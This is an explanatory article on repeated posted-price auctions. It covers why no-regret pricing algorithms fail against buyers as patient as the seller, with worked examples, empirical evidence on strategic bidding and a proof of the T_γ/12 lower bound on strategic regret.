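# Why no-regret learning fails against buyers as patient as the seller in repeated pricing

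## What is repeated pricing, and what would it mean for the seller to learn?

In repeated pricing, a seller offers the same kind of good to the same buyer round after round, without knowing what the buyer would pay for it. In each round the seller names a posted price, a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the buyer accepts or refuses. Economists treat the problem as part of mechanism design, the study of how to write the rules of a transaction when people will respond to them in their own interest. Computer scientists treat it as a learning problem, because every acceptance or refusal gives the seller some information about the buyer. Whether a seller with a long enough record can work out the right price and then charge it depends on how much the buyer cares about later rounds. When the buyer cares about them as much as the seller does, no pricing algorithm can do this.

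Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed posed the question in its modern form in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013), motivated by online advertising. When someone opens a web page, an ad exchange (an automated marketplace for advertising space) sends advertisers' bidding servers a description of the page and the visitor, along with a reserve price, the least the publisher will take. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is greater. But advertisers target their bids so precisely that a nontrivial share of these auctions attract only one bidder. With no second bid, the winner pays the reserve, so the reserve acts as a posted price that the bidder accepts by bidding above it or refuses by bidding below it.

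The same advertiser may want thousands of these slots a day. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) contrasts this with eBay, where the platform sees many similar sales but each buyer appears a few times at most and has no reason to think beyond the current sale. In display advertising, a handful of intermediaries bid on behalf of most advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day, so they have reason to plan ahead.

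### The rules of the game

The game lasts T rounds. The buyer's value, v, is the most the buyer would pay for one unit. It lies between 0 and 1, and the seller does not know it. In the simplest version, v stays the same throughout. Amin and colleagues also study a version in which the buyer draws a new value each round from a fixed distribution, which the seller does not know either. In round t the seller posts a price p_t. The variable a_t is 1 if the buyer accepts and 0 if not. The seller earns a_t·p_t and the buyer gains a_t·(v − p_t). The buyer's surplus is the sum of these gains over all rounds.

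A pricing algorithm is a rule that turns the history of acceptances and refusals into the next price. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) represents it as a tree. The opening price is at the root, and from each price until the last round, one branch leads to the price that follows an acceptance and the other to the price that follows a refusal. The tree for a three-round game has seven prices and covers eight possible sequences of acceptances and refusals.

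The seller announces the whole tree before the first round and cannot depart from it afterwards. This assumption, called commitment, reduces the game to two moves, in which the seller picks a tree and then the buyer picks a path. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2014) defends the assumption as standard in mechanism design and as a fair match for what ad exchanges do. Commitment helps the seller even though it reveals the seller's plans to the buyer. Vanunts and Drutsa cite a series of studies in which sellers who cannot commit earn less.

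The trouble will come from how the buyer picks a path. A truthful buyer, also called myopic, accepts exactly when the price is at most the value and ignores how the answer will affect later prices. A strategic buyer takes the path through the tree with the largest total surplus, which may involve refusing a price well below v or even accepting one above v. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (Drutsa, 2017) gives the example of an algorithm that opens at a price of 1 and, if the buyer accepts, charges nothing from then on. Over ten rounds, a buyer with a value of 0.5 would accept the opening price, paying 1 in total for goods worth 5.

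### How patient is the buyer?

Advertisers usually want their slots soon. Amin and colleagues mention retargeting, the practice of showing an ad to someone who has just looked at the product, where the value of the slot decays quickly, and campaigns for a film, where a slot bought long after the release is almost worthless. Publishers can wait for their money more easily. So the standard model discounts the buyer's gains and leaves the seller's alone. A gain one round later counts for γ times as much, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the buyer maximises

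Σ γ^(t−1) · a_t · (v − p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

The sum of the weights is the buyer's effective horizon:

T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) for γ < 1.

The effective horizon T_γ counts the rounds, weighting each by how much it matters to the buyer. With γ = 0.99, it approaches 100 as the game gets longer but never exceeds it. With γ = 0.999, it is about 632 over 1,000 rounds. With γ = 1, every round counts in full, so T_γ = T.

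Vanunts and Drutsa point out that discounting can also represent uncertainty about how long the relationship will last. If there is a 1 per cent chance after each round that the two parties never meet again, they reach round t with probability 0.99^(t−1). This is the weight that γ = 0.99 gives round t, and T_γ is then the expected number of rounds.

A buyer's patience depends on the length of the game as well as the discount factor. A buyer with γ = 0.999 is fairly patient over a thousand rounds, but over a million rounds their effective horizon, T_γ, is about 1,000, or 0.1% of the seller's horizon, T. Learning depends on how T_γ compares with T, and Amin and colleagues proved that the seller's loss must grow at least in proportion to T_γ.

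A buyer is as patient as the seller if neither discounts, so that both count their gains over T rounds at full weight, or if both discount with the same weights. Vanunts and Drutsa allow each side its own sequence of weights and treat equal sequences as the case that favours neither side. Inflation, for example, erodes the value of later money equally for both. The undiscounted game fits this scheme, with all weights equal to 1 up to round T and 0 afterwards. If both sides discount, the seller's revenue must be weighted too, and the most the seller could hope to collect from a buyer with a fixed value v is v·T_γ instead of v·T, where T_γ is the total weight. A loss proportional to the length of the game then becomes a loss proportional to T_γ.

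### Two measures of the seller's loss

Learning theorists judge an algorithm by its regret, which is what the best fixed choice would have earned minus what the algorithm earned. In repeated pricing, it is hard to say what the best fixed price would have earned, because that depends on how the buyer would have responded to it.

Ordinary regret takes the buyer's behaviour as it was. Let b_t be the highest price the buyer was prepared to accept in round t, whatever the reason. Then

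ordinary regret = max over p of Σ p·1[p ≤ b_t] − Σ a_t·p_t,

where 1[p ≤ b_t] equals 1 if the price p would have gone through and 0 otherwise. For a truthful buyer b_t is simply the value. If values are fresh each round, the natural quantity is an average. Cesa-Bianchi, Cesari and Perchet (2018), in *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations*, write D(p) for the demand curve, the probability that a value is at least p, so that a fixed price p earns p·D(p) per round on average from truthful buyers. Ordinary regret against such buyers is then T times the maximum of p·D(p), minus the algorithm's expected revenue.

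Strategic regret, which Amin and colleagues introduced, replaces the buyer's actual behaviour in the benchmark with truthful behaviour. For a fixed value,

strategic regret = T·v − Σ a_t·p_t.

The benchmark is v because, as Mohri and Muñoz Medina explain, a seller who knew this value could charge slightly less than it in every round. The buyer could not influence the price, so their best choice would be to accept. No arrangement in which the buyer is free to refuse could earn the seller more.

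For values that the buyer draws afresh each round, the benchmark uses the Myerson price p_M, the single price that maximises price times probability of sale:

strategic regret = T·p_M·Pr(v ≥ p_M) − expected revenue.

If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, a price p sells with probability 1 − p, so the expected revenue per round is p(1 − p). This is largest at p = 1/2, which makes the benchmark 1/4 per round, or 250 over a thousand rounds. If the value is fixed at v, the Myerson price is v and the item sells every time, so the two formulas agree.

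Ordinary and strategic regret are equal against a truthful buyer with a fixed value, but they can differ greatly against other buyers. Suppose v = 0.8, T = 1,000, and the buyer refuses every price above 0.1. A good learning algorithm will soon settle near 0.1 and collect a little under 100. Its ordinary regret is small because 0.1 was the best fixed price given this buyer's behavior, but its strategic regret is more than 700. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantee still holds in such a case, but consider it fairly useless.

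Policy regret, a stronger notion from learning theory, doesn't help either. It compares the algorithm's revenue with what the seller would have earned by charging some other fixed price from the start, with the buyer reacting to that price. But a buyer who refuses everything above 0.1 regardless of history would have refused 0.8 in that case too, so policy regret is just as small. The benchmark therefore has to change the buyer as well as the prices.

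From here on, an algorithm is no-regret if its strategic regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round tends to zero, even for the worst possible value or distribution of values. A strategic buyer maximises surplus rather than trying to hurt the seller, so any damage to revenue is a by-product.

### Learning from a truthful buyer

If the buyer is truthful and the value is fixed, the seller can easily find the value by binary search. The seller first offers 1/2. An acceptance places the value in the upper half of the range and a refusal places it in the lower half, and the next offer is the midpoint of the remaining half. After k offers, the seller knows the value to within 1/2^k, so about log₂ T offers narrow the interval to 1/T. The seller then charges the lower end of that interval, losing at most 1/T per round and at most 1 over all remaining rounds. Each search offer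 also loses at most 1, so the total loss is of order log T, or at most about 21 for a million rounds.

Regret of order log T already counts as no-regret, but the seller can do much better. Paes Leme and Schneider (2018), in *Contextual Search via Intrinsic Volumes*, stress that the seller's loss is lopsided. Pricing too low by 0.01 costs the seller 0.01, while pricing too high by 0.01 costs the whole sale. Binary search ignores this difference and can lead to many refusals in a row. If v is exactly 1/2 and there are a million rounds, the buyer accepts the first offer and refuses the next nineteen (3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on). Each refusal costs the seller 1/2, for a total of 9.5.

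Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton found the remedy in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003), the paper that began the study of learning from posted prices. Their search creeps upwards from below. In the version that Mohri and Muñoz Medina describe, it works in phases:

- The seller keeps an interval that contains the value, at first from 0 to 1, and a step size, at first 1/2.
- Starting one step above the bottom of the interval, the seller raises the price a step at a time until the buyer refuses.
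- The gap between the last accepted price and the refused one becomes the new interval, and the seller squares the step size: 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256.
- Once the interval is narrower than 1/T, the seller charges its lower end for the rest of the game.

The seller loses little this way. From the second phase on, the seller searches an interval of width w in steps of w², so the buyer accepts at most 1/w prices. Each accepted price is at most w below the value, so the acceptances in a phase lose at most 1 in total. Each phase has only one refusal, which loses at most v. The loss per phase is therefore at most 2, and the same limit holds for the first phase. There are only about log₂ log₂ T phases because the width shrinks by squaring rather than halving.

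When the buyer has v = 1/2 and the game lasts a million rounds, the phased search takes six phases with one refusal each, and the seller loses 3, compared with 9.5 under binary search. The gap widens in longer games. Over a trillion rounds, the seller loses 19.5 with binary search and 3.5 with the phased search, which then takes seven phases.

Kleinberg and Leighton also proved that no algorithm can beat order log log T for every value, so their search is the best possible up to a constant factor. This limit applies specifically to posted prices. Zuo (2026) shows in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* that a seller who can offer a truthful buyer a menu of options loses only a constant amount. *Dynamic Pricing in Two-Sided Markets* (2026) uses Kleinberg and Leighton's search in an algorithm for a market with several buyers.

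Values that change from round to round are harder to learn about, even with truthful buyers. An acceptance at 0.6 shows only that that round's value was at least 0.6, so the seller must try the same price many times to estimate how often it sells. Kleinberg and Leighton's method, as Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues summarise it, uses a coarse grid of about (T/log T)^(1/4) prices, or about six for 10,000 rounds. It treats them as a multi-armed bandit, the problem of choosing repeatedly among options while observing only the payoff of the one chosen. If the revenue curve p·D(p) is smooth with a single rounded peak, the loss is of order √T, up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm can do substantially better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) estimates that after 10,000 customers, learning has cost the seller roughly 100 customers' worth of revenue. Without the smoothness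 condition, the loss can be as large as order T^(2/3), or about 460 customers' worth by the same rough calculation, though the loss per round still tends to zero.

All of these results require truthful buyers, but Kleinberg and Leighton did not have to assume that people are honest. Their seller faces, in the words of the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, "a pool of buyers, each of whom wants at most one copy" of something like a song. The price each customer sees depends only on what earlier customers did. Someone who will never come back accepts a good price because they gain nothing by refusing it. A buyer on an ad exchange, however, returns moments later, and their response to this price affects the next one.

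## How does a patient buyer defeat a seller that learns?

A returning buyer can refuse prices they would gladly pay in order to see lower ones later. The simplest strategy, described by Amin and colleagues, is to refuse every price above some small number ε, whatever the good is worth to the buyer. The seller sees only acceptances and refusals, and every price above ε has earned nothing.

### Training the algorithm

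Suppose the seller uses UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. UCB scores each price by its average earnings so far plus a bonus, which is larger for prices it has tried less often. Each round, it charges the price with the highest score. There are ten possible prices (0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and a million rounds. The buyer again has a value of 0.8 and accepts only the lowest price, 0.1.

The nine higher prices never earn anything, so UCB returns to them only while their bonuses are large, which is about 2,500 rounds each with the textbook bonus. In the other roughly 978,000 rounds, UCB charges 0.1 and the seller collects about 98,000. Charging 0.1 throughout would have earned 100,000, so the ordinary regret is only about 2,200, while the strategic regret is about 702,000. The buyer's surplus is about 684,000, compared with less than 700 for a truthful buyer. EXP3, which picks prices at random and favours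 those with higher estimated earnings, gradually settles on 0.1 in the same way.

Amin and colleagues remark that the deception works faster the smaller the learner's regret, and a short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Let R be the most ordinary regret that an algorithm can suffer over T rounds, whatever the buyer's threshold. Each refusal costs the algorithm ε compared with charging ε throughout, so the buyer refuses at most R/ε times. In every other round they buy at ε or less. Their surplus is therefore at least

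(v − ε)(T − R/ε).

If the buyer chooses ε = √(vR/T), this falls short of v·T by at most 2√(vRT). Revenue and surplus together cannot exceed v·T, so the seller earns at most 2√(vRT) from a buyer who does at least this well. With v = 0.8 and a million rounds, the seller's revenue is at most about 179,000 for an algorithm with R = 10,000, and about 18,000 for a better one with R = 100. Whenever R grows more slowly than T, the seller's revenue per round tends to zero. The seller's only protection is a minimum price in the algorithm, such as the 0.1 in the UCB example.

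Binary search learns much faster than UCB, and the buyer can mislead it almost at once. A buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, passing up gains of about 2.3 in total. No later price exceeds 1/16, so the buyer recovers the 2.3 within four purchases. Mohri and Muñoz Medina point out that even one false refusal can keep prices below half the buyer's value permanently.

A seller who ignored the record and charged 0.5 in all million rounds would collect 500,000 from this buyer, five times as much as with UCB. The ordinary regret would be 300,000, because the buyer would also have accepted 0.8. Ordinary regret therefore ranks this seller as worse than the UCB seller, who earns far less.

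### Giving the lead to the buyer

The same thing happens in many games besides pricing. In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player who commits to a strategy first, after which the other player responds as well as possible. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player facing any learner with low ordinary regret can secure roughly the leader's payoff in every round, under mild conditions and without discounting. The player can do this by repeating one fixed strategy, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) explains, and the buyer's threshold is such a strategy. The seller formally moves first by announcing an algorithm, but the buyer becomes the leader if that algorithm adapts to whatever the buyer does.

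Deng and colleagues also found games in which EXP3 and similar algorithms let an opponent win more than the leader's payoff. In repeated pricing, the buyer can gain almost nothing beyond the leader's payoff, which is already close to the buyer's full value.

Dawkins, Han and Xu (2021), in *The Limits of Optimal Pricing in the Dark*, study a buyer who consistently imitates someone with different preferences. The seller knows nothing about the buyer beforehand, so it cannot tell the imitator from a person who really has those preferences. In their model, the seller produces divisible goods at some cost and charges a price per unit. If extra units never get more expensive to make, the best imitation reduces the seller's profit to essentially zero. If they do get more expensive, the price has to cover the last and most expensive unit, so the seller keeps a margin on the earlier ones. A seller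 with no production costs has no such margin. The result depends on the buyer settling on an imitation first and the seller then choosing the best prices against it. Imitating a buyer with a value of 0.1 gains nothing against a seller who has irrevocably fixed the price at 0.5.

### Why policy regret does not help

Learning theorists knew that ordinary regret misbehaves when the other side reacts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that its benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the moves the learner actually made while the learner secretly plays something else. They proposed policy regret instead. If r_t(p_1, …, p_t) is the revenue in round t after the prices p_1 to p_t, then

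policy regret = max over p of Σ r_t(p, …, p) − Σ r_t(p_1, …, p_t).

The ordinary benchmark would use r_t(p_1, …, p_(t−1), p), which changes only the current price.

Policy regret captures some failures that ordinary regret misses. A buyer might refuse every price forever if the opening price is above 0.5, and otherwise accept any price up to 0.5. A seller who opens at 0.6 then earns nothing. Ordinary regret is at most 0.5, because after that opening no price would have sold in any later round. Policy regret is 0.5·T, because a seller who charged 0.5 from the start would have sold in every round. Arora and colleagues used an opponent of this kind to prove that no algorithm can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves, the learner can achieve slower growth by repeating each action for a long block of rounds, so that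 the opponent's memory contains little else.

The buyer with the threshold ε has no memory, so r_t(p, …, p) equals r_t(p_1, …, p_(t−1), p) and the two measures are equal. Both hold the buyer's rule fixed, although the buyer adopted it only because the seller had announced an algorithm that lowers prices after refusals.

Later refinements keep this feature. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, showed that low policy regret and low ordinary regret can be incompatible, but that the conflict disappears if both players use no-regret algorithms that react only mildly to recent moves. Even then, a seller can have low regret by both measures and earn hardly any revenue. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, let the benchmark strategy itself react to the history of play. Their measure still holds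 the opponents' strategies fixed, so against a buyer who never pays more than ε, the best strategy in hindsight is to charge ε.

### A hundred rounds and two possible values

A smaller example shows what a buyer loses and gains by refusing. The game lasts 100 rounds, and the buyer's value is either 0.4 or 0.8. The seller announces a test. The price will be 0.6 for the first 10 rounds. If the buyer accepts it in any of them, it stays at 0.6 until the end. Otherwise it drops to 0.4 for the remaining 90 rounds. An indifferent buyer accepts.

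The test would work if the buyer were truthful. A buyer with a value of 0.8 would accept at once and pay 60 in total, and a buyer with a value of 0.4 would refuse ten times and then pay 36. But a strategic buyer who has a value of 0.8 and does not discount will refuse throughout the test, because refusing yields a surplus of 90 × 0.4 = 36, while accepting from the start yields 100 × 0.2 = 20.

The seller now sees the same ten refusals followed by ninety acceptances whichever value the buyer has, so no statistical method can tell the two values apart. The seller collects 36 either way and would have collected 40 by charging 0.4 from the start.

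To get a different answer from the buyer with the higher value, the seller has to lower the test price p until accepting is worth at least as much as refusing:

100 × (0.8 − p) ≥ 36, so p ≤ 0.44.

At 0.44, the buyer accepts and pays 44 in total. The seller learns that the value is 0.8, but only by promising not to charge more than 0.44. If the test takes up k of the T rounds, the highest price this buyer will accept is 0.4 + 0.4·k/T. For a ten-round test in a game of 1,000 rounds, that limit is only 0.404. With a longer test, the seller can charge more but loses more sales to a buyer with a value of 0.4. In the 100-round game, no pricing rule can keep the loss below 20 for both values.

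A sufficiently impatient buyer does better by accepting the seller's price. With γ = 0.9, accepting 0.6 from the start is worth 0.2 × T_γ, or about 2.0, to a buyer with a value of 0.8. Refusing is worth only about 1.4, because the cheap purchases begin in round 11, when the discount weight has fallen to 0.35. The buyer therefore accepts, and the seller collects the full 60. Refusing becomes the better choice when the discount factor rises above about 0.933, an effective horizon of about 15 rounds. Pricing algorithms for impatient buyers work by making refusals last long enough to outweigh the later savings.

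### Knowing the value and using it

A patient buyer has no reason to hide their value when their answers can't affect later prices. Amin and colleagues consider a seller who draws each price at random between 0 and 1 and ignores past answers, so the buyer does best by answering truthfully. After 1,000 rounds, the buyer's value will lie between the highest price they accepted and the lowest they refused, which will typically be about 0.002 apart.

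Now suppose the seller announces the same 1,000 random prices, but adds that the highest accepted price will apply for the next 999,000 rounds. A buyer with a value of 0.8 can accept only prices below 0.01 during the first phase, giving up a surplus of about 320 to earn about 790,000 afterwards. The buyer's answers are no longer reliable, because they now set the later price. The buyer answers truthfully again in the second phase, but only because the seller has already fixed the price.

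*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a related problem in which customers disguise the personal characteristics on which a seller bases its prices. A seller who trusts the reported characteristics loses an amount proportional to the number of rounds, T, and more data does not shrink the error. One remedy uses learning phases with random prices that ignore the characteristics. It reduces the loss to order √T, but the seller has to know what the disguise costs the customer.

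### Do real bidders behave this way?

Amin and colleagues cite *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) as evidence that advertisers act strategically, as do Mohri and Muñoz Medina. Edelman and Ostrovsky obtained a year of bids, from June 2002 to June 2003, for 1,000 leading search markets at Overture, which sold advertising links beside search results. Advertisers paid what they bid. Two rivals would outbid each other by a cent at a time until one reached their limit and dropped to a much lower bid. The other then dropped to a cent above that bid, and the cycle repeated. Software often placed the bids, which form a sawtooth pattern when plotted over time.

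These advertisers were reacting to each other, though, not trying to mislead a seller that learned from their bids. The harm to the seller is also uncertain. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what Overture would have earned from an auction that makes truthful bidding the best choice. For keywords with at least ten bidders, revenue would have been about 7% higher on average, but across all keywords it would have been 34% lower. They inferred each advertiser's value from its highest bid, so both estimates are probably too low.

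In 2005, researchers checked ten keywords on Google and Yahoo! about every seven minutes. The top advertisement typically kept its place for only 14 minutes, and changes in the value of a click can't easily explain such frequent turnover. But the researchers could see only the rankings, not the bids, and they acknowledge that technical causes are possible. In *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search* (2007), Gabbard, Kulesza and colleagues also found more bids that appeared strategic than simple models of independent bidding predict.

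An experiment on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba comes closer to a buyer who waits for the seller to lower the price. According to *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, it involved more than 100 million customers and randomly assigned discounts on goods in their shopping carts. The discounts went to customers who had left the goods there for over 24 hours, according to WashU's *Olin study*. Sales of the discounted goods doubled at first. Later, customers left things in their carts for longer and spent more time looking for bargains. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in the following month, customers who had received discounts paid only 0.02% less for the same items than those who had not.

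A Justice Department exhibit in the US government's case against Google, *With RPO, Advertisers Who Bid Higher Paid Pay Higher Prices Over Time*, shows how Google set minimum prices in display advertising from each advertiser's past bids. In its example, an advertiser who had bid $3 on average faced a minimum of $2, and one who had bid $2 faced a minimum of $1.50. An advertiser with no rivals would therefore have had good reason to bid less, but could respond this way only if it knew or suspected that the programme existed. Mi3, a trade publication, reports that the US states suing Google describe the programme as secret.

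## Why must the loss grow with the buyer's patience?

UCB, EXP3 and binary search all fail against a patient buyer, but a cleverer algorithm might still succeed. It could mix random prices with long tests, or reward early acceptances with later discounts. Amin and colleagues proved that no such design works. Let γ_t be the weight that the buyer gives to round t, so that T_γ = γ_1 + … + γ_T. The weights can follow any pattern as long as they are positive, never exceed 1 and never rise from one round to the next. Then for every pricing algorithm there is a value v for which

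strategic regret ≥ T_γ/12.

The algorithm may draw its prices at random, with regret averaged over the draws. When designing it, the seller may know T and all of the buyer's weights, but not v. The v that causes the loss can depend on the algorithm. For example, a seller who always charges 1/2 loses nothing if v is 1/2, but loses every sale if v is 1/4.

| Buyer's discount factor | Rounds (T) | Effective horizon (T_γ) | Loss is at least | Loss per round is at least |
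|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 100 | 8.3 | 0.0083 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 632 | 53 | 0.053 |
| 0.999 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 0.00008 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 83 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 83,333 | 0.083 |

If the buyer does not discount, the loss per round is at least 1/12 however long the game lasts, so no algorithm is no-regret. No-regret learning is also impossible whenever the buyer's effective horizon T_γ stays above some fixed fraction of T. For example, a discount factor of 1 − 1/T gives an effective horizon of about 0.63·T. If T_γ grows more slowly, say like √T, the seller must still lose an amount of order √T, but the loss per round can tend to zero.

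### From many rounds to one sale

The proof replaces the repeated game with a single sale. For a fixed pricing algorithm and each possible value b, it works out how the game would go if the buyer had that value and played optimally. The result is a list of T prices, each accepted or refused.

A seller with only one unit could ask the buyer to report a value. If the buyer reports b, the seller draws one round from the list for b, choosing round t with probability γ_t/T_γ, and repeats that round's outcome. If the list shows an acceptance at 0.3, the buyer gets the unit and pays 0.3. If it shows a refusal, there is no sale.

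Let x(b) be the probability that a buyer who reports b gets the unit, and m(b) their average payment. Then

x(b) = Σ γ_t·a_t / T_γ and m(b) = Σ γ_t·a_t·p_t / T_γ,

where the prices and answers come from the list for b, averaged over any random draws. A buyer with value v who reports b can expect a surplus of v·x(b) − m(b). Multiplied by T_γ, this is exactly what they would earn in the repeated game by copying a buyer with value b.

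In the hundred-round test from the previous section, with a test price of 0.44 and no discounting, a buyer with a value of 0.4 refuses ten times and then buys ninety units at 0.4. Every round is equally likely to be drawn, so x(0.4) = 0.9 and m(0.4) = 0.36. A buyer with a value of 0.8 buys all hundred units at 0.44, so x(0.8) = 1 and m(0.8) = 0.44. With γ = 0.9, the ten refusals would carry about 65% of the total weight, and x(0.4) would be only about 0.35.

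Nobody could hold this sale in practice, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. That doesn't affect the argument, because multiplying by T_γ turns any result about x and m into one about the buyer's discounted surplus and payments in the repeated game.

### Why a false report does not pay

Suppose a buyer with value v considers reporting b. In the repeated game, this corresponds to giving the answers that a buyer with value b would give. But the list for v comes from an optimal strategy, which earns at least as much as copying anyone else. Therefore

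v·x(v) − m(v) ≥ v·x(b) − m(b).

This makes the single sale incentive compatible, meaning that no buyer gains by behaving like a buyer with another value. The sale is also voluntary, because a buyer in the repeated game can refuse every price and get zero surplus. An optimal strategy therefore never gives a negative total surplus, so v·x(v) − m(v) ≥ 0.

Economists call this kind of conversion the revelation principle. It depends on the seller's commitment, because copying works only if the same answers lead to the same prices, or to prices drawn from the same distribution.

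### Two possible values are enough

In the single sale, the seller's loss on a buyer with value v is v − m(v). Three observations show how large it must be for some buyer:

- The loss is at least as large as the buyer's surplus, v·x(v) − m(v), because x(v) is at most 1.
- The buyer's surplus is at least what they would get by reporting b, which is v·x(b) − m(b).
- A buyer with value b does not pay more on average than the goods are worth to them, so m(b) ≤ b·x(b), and x(b) is at least m(b)/b.

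Together these give

v − m(v) ≥ v·x(b) − m(b) ≥ (v − b)·m(b)/b.

Amin and colleagues set b = 1/4 and v = 1/2. The factor (v − b)/b is then 1, which leaves

1/2 − m(1/2) ≥ m(1/4).

A buyer with a value of 1/2 could copy a buyer with a value of 1/4 and get the same goods for the same money. The goods are worth twice as much to the first buyer, who would keep a surplus at least as large as the payment. The seller therefore loses at least as much on the first buyer as it earns from the second.

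The seller always loses at least 1/12 on one of the two buyers. If it loses less than 1/6 on the buyer with a value of 1/2, then m(1/4) is also less than 1/6, so it loses more than 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12 on the buyer with a value of 1/4. Otherwise, it loses at least 1/6 on the buyer with a value of 1/2.

The two extremes are fixed prices of 1/4 and 1/2. Charging 1/4 earns the full 1/4 from the lower-value buyer but loses 1/4 on the higher-value buyer. Charging 1/2 loses nothing on the higher-value buyer but earns nothing from the lower-value one.

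Amin and colleagues give the bound as 1/12 in the published paper and describe it as loose. A preprint gives 1/10 instead, although its appendix proves 1/12.

If the buyer does not discount, all rounds have the same weight, so the loss in the repeated game is T times the loss in the single sale, or at least T/12. This completes the proof for this case. Amin and colleagues point out that the seller could do just as well by repeating the single sale in every round and ignoring all earlier rounds.

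### When only the buyer discounts

If the buyer discounts and the seller does not, the single sale undercounts the later rounds. It gives round t the weight γ_t, while strategic regret counts every round in full. The difference between the two is

strategic regret − T_γ·(v − m(v)) = Σ (1 − γ_t)·(v − a_t·p_t),

averaged over any random draws. The bound carries over to the repeated game if this difference is never negative. That would be obvious if the buyer never paid more than v, but some algorithms give the buyer a reason to overpay. Under the algorithm from the first section that charges 1 once and nothing afterwards, a buyer with a value of 0.5 overpays by 0.5 in the first round.

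Because v − a_t·p_t is at least a_t·(v − p_t), the difference is at least the buyer's undiscounted surplus minus their discounted surplus. So it is enough to show that an optimal buyer's undiscounted surplus is no smaller than their discounted surplus.

This could fail for a buyer who gained early and overpaid late. Suppose there are two rounds with weights 1 and 0.5, and the buyer gains 0.5 in the first and loses 0.6 in the second. Their surplus is 0.2 with discounting and −0.1 without it. But an optimal buyer would refuse the second price and keep the 0.5. Overpaying makes sense only if later gains make up for it, and those gains count for more without discounting. In the ten-round example with γ = 0.9, the buyer loses 0.5 in the first round and gains 0.5 in each of the other nine, for a surplus of about 2.3 with discounting and 4 without.

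Amin and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last round. Let g_t be the buyer's expected gain in round t, S_t the buyer's discounted surplus from round t to the end, and U_t the same sum without the discount weights. They show that S_t ≤ γ_t·U_t in every round.

- In the last round the two sides are equal, because S_T = γ_T·g_T and U_T = g_T.
- Now suppose the claim holds for round t + 1. The buyer could refuse everything from that round on, so S_(t+1) is not negative. Since γ_(t+1) is positive, U_(t+1) is not negative either.
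- It follows that S_t = γ_t·g_t + S_(t+1) ≤ γ_t·g_t + γ_(t+1)·U_(t+1) ≤ γ_t·(g_t + U_(t+1)) = γ_t·U_t. The second inequality holds because the weights never rise.

In the first round, this gives S_1 ≤ γ_1·U_1 ≤ U_1, as required.

Zuo, who extends the theorem to menus, proves a closely related fact with a shorter argument that also works here. If we multiply S_1 by 1/γ_1 − 1 and each later S_t by 1/γ_t − 1/γ_(t−1), and add the results, the total is not negative, because none of the sums S_1, …, S_T or their multipliers is negative. The gain g_t appears with weight γ_t in each of the sums S_1 to S_t, whose multipliers add up to 1/γ_t − 1, so its coefficient in the total is γ_t·(1/γ_t − 1) = 1 − γ_t. The total is therefore Σ (1 − γ_t)·g_t, which is the undiscounted surplus minus the discounted surplus.

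Both arguments fail if the buyer's weights rise from one round to the next. With weights of 0.5 and 1, a buyer would overpay by 0.6 in the first round to gain 0.4 in the second. Their weighted surplus is 0.1, but the seller, who counts both rounds in full, collects 0.2 more than the goods were worth.

When the weights never rise, strategic regret is at least T_γ·(v − m(v)). This is at least T_γ/12 for v = 1/4 or v = 1/2, which proves the theorem.

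The true loss can be much larger than the single-sale loss multiplied by T_γ. In the hundred-round test with γ = 0.9 and a test price of 0.6, a buyer with a value of 0.8 pays 0.6 every time, and the seller loses 20. The single-sale loss is 0.2, so the estimate is only 2. If the value is 0.4, the seller loses 4, compared with an estimate of 2.6.

The bound is also weak when the buyer is very impatient. With γ = 0.5, T_γ never exceeds 2, so the lower bound on the loss is at most 1/6 even over a million rounds. Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore combine it with Kleinberg and Leighton's lower bound for truthful buyers. For every algorithm, some buyer value causes a loss of at least T_γ/12 or C·log log T, whichever is larger, where C is a fixed constant.

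### When both sides discount alike

If the seller uses the same weights as the buyer, its loss is

T_γ·v − Σ γ_t·a_t·p_t = T_γ·(v − m(v)).

Vanunts and Drutsa define discounted regret in this way, with the total of the seller's weights in place of T. The single sale now measures the loss exactly, so the argument about undiscounted surplus is unnecessary. The weights no longer have to fall over time, and the game can go on forever if their sum is finite.

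Whatever the weights are, the seller loses at least T_γ/6 on a buyer with a value of 1/2 or at least T_γ/12 on a buyer with a value of 1/4. Each bound is a third of v·T_γ, the most the seller could have collected from a buyer with value v.

The buyer's patience matters only relative to the seller's. Suppose both sides halve the value of money from each round to the next. The buyer then cares about little beyond the next few rounds, but so does the seller, and the seller can still lose a third of the possible revenue. If only the buyer discounts this steeply, the seller can lose far less. Drutsa's *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders* (2019) contrasts a loss proportional to the number of rounds T when the buyer's discount factor γ is 1 with a loss of order log log T, which a suitable algorithm achieves for any fixed γ below 1.

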